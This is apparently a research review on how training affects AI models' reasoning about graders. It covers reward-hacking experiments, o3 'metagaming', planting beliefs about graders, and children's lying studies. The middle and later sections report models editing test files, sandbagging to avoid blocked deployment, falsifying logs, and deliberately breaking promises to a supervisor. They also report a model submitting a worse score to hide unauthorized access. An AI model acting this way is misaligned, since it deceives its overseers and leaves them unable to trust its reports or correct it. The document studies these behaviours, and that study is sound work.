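Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions to programming problems and found that it cheated more. The cheating was reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. The model had to write short functions and could see some tests for each one, including one that was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails this test, so to pass it the model has to add a special case that returns 20 for those three numbers. The researchers counted this as a hack.

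The researchers began by telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks. They then sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They also checked the results by hand and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed, which left 146 training examples.

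They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions together with the prompts that had encouraged hacking, and another on the same solutions without the encouragement, as if the model had written them in response to an ordinary request. They also ran both kinds of training on hacks alone, and tested every version on new problems of the same kind.

| Solutions in training | Prompt in training | Hacking after training |
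|---|---|---|
| All honest | Encouragement kept | Lower than before training |
| All honest | Encouragement removed | Significantly higher than before training |
| All hacks | Encouragement kept | Slightly higher than with honest solutions and no encouragement |
| All hacks | Encouragement removed | Highest |

Training on honest solutions could produce nearly as much hacking as training on actual hacks, but a reader of the post objected that this comparison is uneven. A model that trains on hacks with the encouragement in place may learn to hack only when encouraged. *Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the objection. It trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that they could cheat on by tampering with the file that checked their answers. The models used this loophole in nearly every attempt when the training prompt pointed to it, but almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed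 that part of the prompt after training.

A special case in a function is not deceptive by itself, because it is visible in the code and the model doesn't have to say anything false. The experiment is still relevant to whether honesty and deception share machinery, because an honest solution and a hack can both start with the same reasoning about how the tests will evaluate the function. This reasoning is a simple kind of evaluator-modeling, with automatic tests as the evaluator.

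### Reinforced reasoning or traces of the prompt

GPT-4o-mini wrote its reasoning before each function, and the training examples included this reasoning. About 50% of the examples mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed the wrong test and considered adding a condition to work around it, but decided to implement the correct logic first. Most examples looked less suspicious than this one. The researchers sampled ten at random and labelled seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

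Azarbal and colleagues think that training on this reasoning made the model more likely to consider hacking, and therefore to hack. Invented numbers show how this could happen even though every example ends honestly. Suppose a model hacks only after thinking about the tests. Before training, it thinks about them in 10% of its answers and hacks in 40% of those, so it hacks 4% of the time. After training, it thinks about them in 40% of its answers, because so many of the examples discuss tests, and hacks in 20% of those, because none of the examples ends in a hack. It now hacks 8% of the time. Training strengthened its preference for honest solutions, but not enough to offset how much more often it thinks about the tests. Thinking about the tests resembles s in the three-answer example.

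The same training could reduce hacking in a model that already thinks about tests a great deal. Suppose a model thinks about tests in 90% of its answers and hacks in 60% of those, so it hacks in 54% of all its answers. If training lowered the two rates to 60% and 30%, it would hack in 18%. The researchers saw something like this when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the encouragement. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. In every model, removing the encouragement from the training prompts still led to more hacking than keeping it.

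The solutions may also have carried subtler traces of the original prompt. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text, even though a reader would find no sign of the trait in it. This seems to happen mainly when both models come from the same base model. Removing the encouragement also increased hacking, compared with keeping it, in models other than GPT-4o-mini, so Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

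Another reader compared the experiment to a known technique in which developers generate answers with a useful prompt, then train the model on those answers without the prompt, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. On this account, every solution written under the encouragement reflects it to some degree, even if it contains no hack. The model would then learn to act as though someone had told it to pass the tests at any cost. This would change what the model tries to do, which is closer to a rise in a_d than in s, and it could happen even if honest solutions and hacks had no steps in common.

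Training on the functions alone, without the reasoning, would help to separate these explanations. One reader guessed that this would remove most of the increase in hacking. The researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable, and predicted that halving the mentions of tests in the training set would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

Turner, who had suggested before the experiment that perfect labels might still lead to bad behaviour, sees the result as a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. But the reasoning in this experiment was text, and the training directly taught the model to write more text like it. A commenter pointed out that training certainly reinforces a line of reasoning that appears in a rewarded answer, but may not reinforce the internal computation that produced those words. Training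 makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honest and dishonest answers can share a step in written reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they share a part of the network.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary training, where nobody generates answers under a prompt that encourages cheating. Azarbal and colleagues say their method is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. When they kept the prompt the same throughout, training on honest solutions reduced hacking, even though those solutions contained just as much reasoning about tests. *Steering RL training* reports a comparable result in reinforcement learning on programming problems. Models trained with a loophole that let them overwrite their grading function exploited it in about 79% of cases. In another 14%, they gave a correct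 answer but also tried to overwrite the function. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of cases, as did the model before training.

Ordinary rewards could still make a model think about its grader more often if doing so improves its honest answers, as it does when the model explains a repair to a reviewer. In the programming experiment, thinking about the tests doesn't help the model write an honest function, so the extra thought about them had to come from the special prompt.

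### Reversing the prompts

The contrast between prompts can also reduce misbehaviour. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) had models write answers under one prompt, scored them as usual, and then updated the models as if they had written them under a more permissive prompt. For example, a model might write an email when told to be honest to the user, and then be updated as if it had been told to lie. Over many such updates, the model learns to answer honestly even when the prompt invites dishonesty.

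The researchers designed this method for training in which the reward itself is faulty. In their main test of deception, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote email responses, and a lie detector caught 70% of lies. A truthful response scored 1, a detected lie scored −1, and an undetected lie scored 2. They trained a reward model to prefer higher-scoring responses, then used it in about 300 steps of GRPO.

If the reward model reproduced these scores exactly, a lie told at random would score 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. A lying model would outscore a truthful one only if its lies escaped detection more than two thirds of the time. This training therefore rewards deception only when the model learns which kinds of lie the detector misses, so it rewards a form of evaluator-modeling along with the lies.

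Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 49 percentage points, while recontextualized training kept it close to its starting level. Recontextualized models also had a higher ground-truth reward, which gives every deceptive response a score of zero. Telling the model throughout ordinary training to be honest did not work as well, and neither did a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. A penalty strong enough to prevent deception also limited how much the model improved.

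With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the results were quite different:

| | Deceptive responses | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized training | 6.0% | 1.71 |

Ordinary training now reduced deception by more than half. The ground-truth reward doubled, far more than the drop in lying could explain, so the model must also have become much better at writing truthful emails that the reward model scored highly. This is close to the case described by the objection from shared parts. If learning to satisfy the evaluator honestly had strongly increased the tendency to deceive, deception should have risen here rather than fallen. The researchers did not measure how convincing the remaining lies were, so the model's capacity for deception may still have grown. The reward model may also have favoured qualities,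 such as good style, that have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

Recontextualization also reduced hacking in two other settings. In one, the model answered requests that came with easily gamed criteria, such as a keyword count. In the other, it wrote functions after seeing tests that included a wrong one. In the first setting, using the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them always increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it, and irrelevant training prompts did not help. In the lie detector experiment, however, the researchers later found that pairing responses with random instructions could also reduce deception, because the mismatch limits how far GRPO changes the model. Some of the benefit there may come from this limit rather than from teaching the model to resist an invitation to lie.

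The method has drawbacks. It somewhat weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which is unsurprising because it trains them on honest emails paired with instructions to lie. It also made it harder to get the models to misbehave on request. They may have lost some of their ability to misbehave, or they may have kept it and become less likely to use it.

Reasoning about an evaluator can have opposite effects under the two contrasts. A model that considers an incorrect test and rejects the hack might learn to think about hacking, or it might learn to reject hacks even under pressure. The outcome seems to depend on whether the training prompt makes the honest answer look like an ordinary response to an innocent request or like a refusal to do something the prompt allowed. The amount of reasoning about evaluators in the rewarded answers therefore poorly predicts how training will change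 a model's disposition.

### Teaching young children what others believe

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a better understanding of other people's beliefs leads children to lie more. The researchers took three-year-olds who had been unable to lie and taught one group about mental states and a control group about physical concepts. They assigned the children to the groups at random (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015), which matters because the ability to lie and the understanding of beliefs normally develop at around the same time.

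The children were tested with a game of hide-and-seek that they could win by lying to an experimenter about where a sticker was. After the training, those who had learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The control group was significantly less inclined to lie. Learning about mental states had apparently given the first group knowledge they could use to lie.

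The researchers, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, argue that the children had not just memorized their lessons, because they applied them to a new social problem and could still do so a month later.

However, the game rewarded lying. The researchers tested the children on six consecutive days, and a child who misled the experimenter did better each time. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that lying kept increasing in both groups over these days, with the trained group always ahead. The control children must have learned from the game, from growing familiarity with the experimenter, or from something else outside their lessons. The lessons about beliefs may therefore have helped the trained children discover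 sooner that lying helped them in the game, without making them more inclined to lie when they gained nothing by it.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on kind lies with older children. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The researcher who handed it over said she had chosen it personally and asked how the child liked it. A child who told her they liked it, but told a second researcher they didn't, had lied to spare her feelings. The researchers recruited 115 children and left out the 35 who lied this way at the start. After other exclusions, 66 remained.

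Thirty-two of these children attended four weekly lessons of 40 minutes about what characters in stories thought and felt. The other 34 read stories about physical events. The table gives average scores for understanding mental states, out of 8, and for lying, out of 2. A child got one point for telling the lie and another for backing it up plausibly.

| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
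|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding, control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Lying, trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Lying, control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Lying rose and fell with understanding, as one would expect if lying depends on understanding. But across individual children, gains in understanding explained only 6.4% of the variation in lying two weeks after the lessons.

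The lessons also contained some deception. Gao and colleagues removed a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the test, but they kept one in which a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that the friend's mother wants her home. The class then discussed what a character could say to change someone's mind. The trained children might therefore have learned from examples of lying as well as from a better understanding of beliefs. They also wrote their own stories, which the control group did not.

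*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) involved no training. It tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, beginning when they were nearly four on average. Children's understanding that people can want different things predicted how their lying developed, as did their understanding that someone who has not seen something may not know about it. Understanding that someone can hold a false belief did not. The ability to hold back an automatic response also predicted lying, presumably because a liar has to suppress the true answer.

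If the same were true of language models, the lookup that tracks who can see whom would be a better place to search for a shared component than the circuits that answer questions about false beliefs. Honest explanations would seldom require holding back the true answer.

The experiments with children support one part of the objection from shared parts, namely that teaching someone about other people's minds can lead to more lying even when lying isn't rewarded during the lessons. Ding's group later found that, conversely, teaching children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game improved their understanding of minds.

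But the children's honesty had a different cause from a language model's. Many psychologists had assumed that three-year-olds are honest at least partly because they do not realize that another person's beliefs can differ from reality. On this view, they want the sticker but don't know how to get it by lying, so teaching them how changes their behaviour. A pretrained language model already has much of the ability to deceive. If it is honest, there is some other reason, such as a preference it acquired in training, and slightly improving its evaluator-modeling need not affect that preference.

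The comparison also cannot show how a gradient spreads credit inside a network. Teachers discussed beliefs with the older children and gave them feedback on their answers, which is more like training a model directly on belief questions than rewarding it for honest explanations. Nobody rewarded the children for honesty during the lessons, whereas a model rewarded each time it admits a failed repair also gets practice at being honest when lying might have benefited it.

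### Training for persuasion

The experiments on persuasion selected for changes in what people believed, without rewarding either honesty or lying. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. It measured how far people's opinions moved compared with those of a control group. It then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

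Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The clearest comparison between training methods used two Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters:

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model rates most persuasive | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
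| Fine-tuning on highly persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |

The reward model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This process never changed the chatbot's weights, so it could not have strengthened a component shared by honest and deceptive replies. The result shows only that, among the replies the chatbot could already write, the more persuasive ones contained slightly more false claims.

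Fine-tuning did change the models' weights, and the fine-tuned models became more accurate. If practice at persuasion automatically made models less truthful, their accuracy should have fallen. But this is a weak test, because fine-tuning did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The largest change came from OpenAI's own training of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two models were probably about the same size, so the difference most likely came from post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed what that training rewarded, so outsiders can't tell whether it rewarded false claims.

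The researchers' own methods could reward false claims indirectly, because the reward model judged only how persuasive a reply was. If a reply with three true claims and one false one was more persuasive than a shorter reply with only true claims, the method would select it. This differs from the programming experiment, in which hacking rose although nothing rewarded it.

However, being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but its persuasiveness did not improve. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The amount of information did predict persuasion. When the researchers compared different instructions to the models, each additional factual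 claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

This suggests that accuracy falls because a model trying to make as many factual claims as possible runs out of well-supported ones and starts to include doubtful ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims in an average conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

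These false claims may be mistakes. The researchers checked whether claims were true, not whether the models represented them as false, so a fall in accuracy is not evidence of deception in the sense used here. A model that did not represent its listener's beliefs could also produce this pattern by giving longer lists of facts.

The researchers also tested the role of evaluator-modeling more directly, by measuring how much knowing the listener helps a model persuade. They gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases the participant's age, education, political party and other details. This added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

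Combining the most effective methods made a much larger difference. Opinions moved by 15.9 points in the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition. If persuasion relies mostly on a large supply of relevant claims, practice at modeling a listener may add little to a model's ability to mislead people in political conversations.

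The small effect of personalization does not settle this, because even models without personal details could adapt their arguments to what the person wrote over a conversation that averaged seven turns. A reviewer who scores thousands of explanations gives a model far more opportunity to learn her habits than a participant does in nine minutes. She can also check claims about a repair against the code, so a long list of facts may persuade her less than it persuades someone discussing politics.

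## Reasoning about graders during the training of large models

Researchers designed the experiments on programming problems and emails to test one effect, using small datasets or short training runs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published observations from training their own large models, which was not meant to teach the models about their evaluators. In one run, the model wrote more and more about how its work would be judged, although it seldom succeeded in cheating. The objection from shared parts predicts something similar. But this run rewarded finished tasks rather than honesty, and the researchers saw the change in the model's writing, not in its circuits.

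### What changed in OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, then trained it for safety, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya and published by OpenAI, compares the reasoning of checkpoints saved before the safety training.

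They looked for metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario a task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one test, the instructions told the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. A late checkpoint considered using code anyway to be sure of its answer, but decided to obey because it reasoned that someone monitoring the conversation would see the code run.

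Metagaming overlaps with evaluator-modeling. A model that explains the billing repair has to think about what the reviewer knows, but she is part of the task. The model would be metagaming if it also wondered whether a hidden program would later check the invoices, even if it guessed wrong or never decided whether it was in a test. One late checkpoint referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in one passage about how its answer would be scored.

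Schoen and Nitishinskaya used alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves well when it has an opportunity or a reason not to, and capability tests, which were difficult engineering tasks. Metagaming became more common on both as training went on. On the alignment tests, the rate at which the model explicitly said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. The rate stayed at zero on the capability tests, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test.

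In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not just a result of the model writing more. The model's actions changed too, with later checkpoints more often searching their working environment for a grader. These checkpoints also came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the task, which the researchers noticed only by reading many transcripts by hand.

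The model's incentives also affected how much it reasoned about being evaluated. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a possible reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased considerably over training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment.

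Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments throughout this period. The late checkpoint also showed no sign of the openly malicious character that some models develop after training on cheating or insecure code.

More reasoning about evaluators did not always come with more deception. In one test, the model privately answered a survey that would determine what powers it received in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. Over training, the model thought more about oversight and considered a wider range of theories about what was being rewarded. It already took the misaligned action at a high rate, and that rate fluctuated with no net change. In many other alignment tests, misaligned actions increased or stayed at a similarly high rate.

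Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model became more inclined to think about evaluation during this period, but not significantly more accurate at judging whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. That is consistent with training redirecting an ability rather than strengthening it, although recognising a test is only one part of evaluator-modeling. The model may have improved at predicting what a grader would accept, which this comparison did not measure.

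### Why rewards for ordinary success could have this effect

Reasoning about graders could become more common during training even if the model never cheats. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model makes 100 honest attempts at the same programming task. In 10 of them, it considers what hidden tests might check, which reminds it to handle unusual inputs, and 60% of those attempts pass. Of the other 90, 50% pass, so the overall pass rate is 51%. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the attempts in which the model considers the tests have an average advantage of +0.09 and the rest have an average advantage of −0.01, so training will make the model consider the tests more often.

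If thinking about the tests had made no difference, both groups would have passed equally often, and their average advantage would have been zero. Training would then not have systematically increased such thinking, even though many rewarded attempts contained it. Reward therefore strengthens the shared parts only if answers that use them score better than the answers the model would otherwise give. This is why evaluator-modeling in the three-answer example grew only while the model still gave untailored answers.

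Something like this probably happened in o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward and that extensive reinforcement learning might therefore select for it in many capable models. If so, reasoning about graders became more common in o3 because it earned reward, whereas in the experiment with perfect labels it became more common because the researchers trained the model on text that contained it.

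The o3 findings therefore support the claim that a model can come to reason more about its evaluators without being rewarded for much cheating. They are weaker evidence about rewards for honesty, because a model can write a program that passes its tests, give a false account of how it wrote it, and still receive the same test-based reward. "Very low" also allows for some successful cheats, which may have contributed to the increase in reasoning about evaluators. The researchers counted what the model wrote, but they did not identify a circuit that grew or test whether the model uses the same circuit to explain something honestly to a reader.

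### What remained after safety training

OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, including for safety. The effect of this further training on metagaming varied greatly between tests. In the impossible coding task, the model gets a software problem it cannot solve and is tested on whether it falsely claims success. In the log test, the model has an explicit goal and records readings above a permitted limit, so honest reporting would bring penalties. In the sandbagging test, a high score prevents deployment.

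| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success of the log test may mean that the model learned to report honestly for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the sandbagging test, which they describe as a rare case, metagaming and misaligned actions both rose. The released model's reasoning suggested that it sandbagged at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment.

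They also explain why safety training might leave metagaming in place. If a model fails an alignment test because it misjudged what the grader would reward, training can either give it a better motive or correct its guess about the grader. The second may be the smaller change, and both earn the same reward. The respondent in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* described the same ambiguity for perfect raters, but here the model already writes about its grader.

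Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use, at least in writing. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives its behaviour, because the model can write about its grader and then do something else, or act on a belief about its grader that it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends causally on such beliefs.

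Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

1. They choose two equally good ways of doing something. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. They invent a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, while the users of AI models prefer loops. A language model turns this description into thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and forum posts.
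3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, in the same way as a model learns from text in pretraining. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and count how often each uses a comprehension.
5. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points towards the grader's preference. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users instead, and near zero for one that ignored both. A feature that appears in 95% of programs can rise by only 5 points, so the researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no such ceiling.

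Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a trap. In one of the paper's examples, a model sided with the users because it thought the real grader would reward that. The synthetic documents avoid this problem by making the preference part of what the model seems to know. They describe only what each party rewards or prefers, not how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

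The opposing preference is necessary because a model may generalise from one party to another. If it learns only that graders reward comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too and use them to be helpful. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began using comprehensions.

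Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers think this version had learned its preference only weakly, since the original model already favoured the grader.

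### Grader preferences and broken promises

The researchers then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training. The three coding style choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of parties in both directions.

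Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If the grader's gap had grown because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better and became more responsive to everyone described in them, the other gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on the short Python tasks, but smaller and less consistent on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

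Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise in order to finish the task.

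| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Some of these broken promises were clearly deceptive. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint wrote that leadership would treat a broken commitment as a serious failure, but that the grader would probably check only whether the tests passed. It planned to make the promise and use the tool anyway, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." In the log test, too, the two beliefs produced a small difference in falsification at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

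The figures also show that the late checkpoint was not simply more dishonest. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did, 9% of the time compared with 24%. A simple formula separates two changes. Let the log-odds of breaking the promise be b + kg, where g is +1 if the grader rewards finishing and −1 if it rewards honesty. The general inclination to break promises is b, and k measures how much more the grader's preference counts than the leadership's opposite one. Fitting this to the table gives

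- early checkpoint: b ≈ −0.8, k ≈ 0.4
- late checkpoint: b ≈ −0.2, k ≈ 2.1

The general inclination rose somewhat, but dependence on the grader rose about fivefold.

In the original three-answer example, stronger evaluator-modeling left the odds between honesty and deception unchanged, but in the late checkpoint, the choice between them depends on what the model believes about the evaluator. Better predictions of the evaluator would make such a model more likely to be honest where the evaluator rewards honesty and can check for it, and more likely to deceive where a lie would score well.

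It also provides some of the evidence missing from the dialogue about simulated raters in suits, which assumed a model that chooses its actions by their predicted ratings. The late checkpoint did this to a considerable degree in these two tests. That is some evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce reward optimizers, though it falls short of the result he said would refute the prediction.

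These results call for caution. The documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent, because both sets reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate at the early checkpoint. At the late checkpoint, the 87% was close to the original rate, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing left an existing tendency toward dishonesty in place rather than creating it. The opposite belief nearly removed that tendency.

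Højmark and colleagues point out that all the evidence for an increase over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short, simple tasks. They had to refine the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or poor documents. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways they did not look for. Differences in how believable the documents were could bias the comparison between two parties, but should affect early and late checkpoints about equally.

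### When training does reward cheating

The same researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the trained one. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

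Nothing in the synthetic documents mentioned editing test files. If these models had learned only that trick, they would have had no reason to switch between comprehensions and loops to suit the grader. Being rewarded for cheating thus seems to have taught them something more general about satisfying graders. But their training rewarded cheating often, so the result is only weak evidence about what honest rewards do. The o3 run is more informative about honest rewards because successful cheating was rare in it.

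Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur without each other, because metagaming concerns whether a model thinks about its evaluators, while reward-seeking concerns whether they influence what it does. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of this work, a model might reason at length about its overseers and then ignore their preferences. A model could also pursue a grader's approval without metagaming if the task itself described the grader.

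### A test with odd and even numbers

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested the conflict between instructions and reward much more simply, by asking o3 checkpoints for a number and hinting in the prompt that a number that broke the instruction would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, no matter how the researchers phrased the instruction.

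The model's use of the hint seems to have depended on how the hint was labelled, not just on its being there. The model ignored the hint when the field containing it had a label such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". When the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure, notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. It sometimes did so even after the prompt had stated that this would be misaligned and unwanted.

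The model still sometimes broke the instruction even when told that a person would read its reasoning whenever it did so. In some attempts, it argued that the threat was probably a bluff, since nobody could review such a large dataset. A system that predicted evaluators well would take a credible warning seriously, so this argument may have been a justification for an answer the model already favoured. Deceiving evaluators requires predicting them accurately, and more reasoning about them does not necessarily make those predictions more accurate.

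The model may have valued the reward itself, or pursued it to protect some other aim. The post's author concludes that the reasoning is too convoluted to tell which. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a model with a hidden long-term aim would be unlikely to reveal its misbehaviour for such a trivial reward. The author replies that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that misbehaving would have bad consequences for it.

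### Reasoning that never reaches the page

This evidence depends partly on what models write, but Anthropic has also looked for reasoning about graders in their activations. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, Anthropic says that the model speculated more and more during training about what a grader would check, and calls this the most concerning trend in that training. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the card, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

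The findings for a later model, Claude Fable 5, come closer to identifying an internal part. Probes on its activations could detect whether it was working in an environment with an easily exploited grader. This distinction became sharper over training, and unwritten reasoning about graders increased. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, which supports the explanation that such reasoning becomes more common because it increases reward.

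The behaviour it earned reward for is less alarming. Steering mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders favour, and Anthropic saw no marked increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. Making those environments look more like ordinary use changed some of the same habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other influences must also have shaped them.

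These experiments meet part of the standard for a shared component, since intervening on a representation of the evaluator changed the model's behaviour. They don't establish that honest and deceptive answers rely on the same representation, because Anthropic did not compare how steering affects each.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which predicting an evaluator clearly helped a model deceive. The model had gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Knowing what would satisfy a checker normally helps a model do good work, but here it helped the model hide what it had done. A single episode cannot show which parts of the network produced the prediction, or whether training on honest work had strengthened them.

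As Højmark and colleagues note, the findings on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 concern awareness of graders and do not directly measure reward-seeking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That is an overall judgement about the model's behaviour, so it cannot show whether unspoken reasoning about graders increased or decreased.

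### Fixed habits or flexible pursuit

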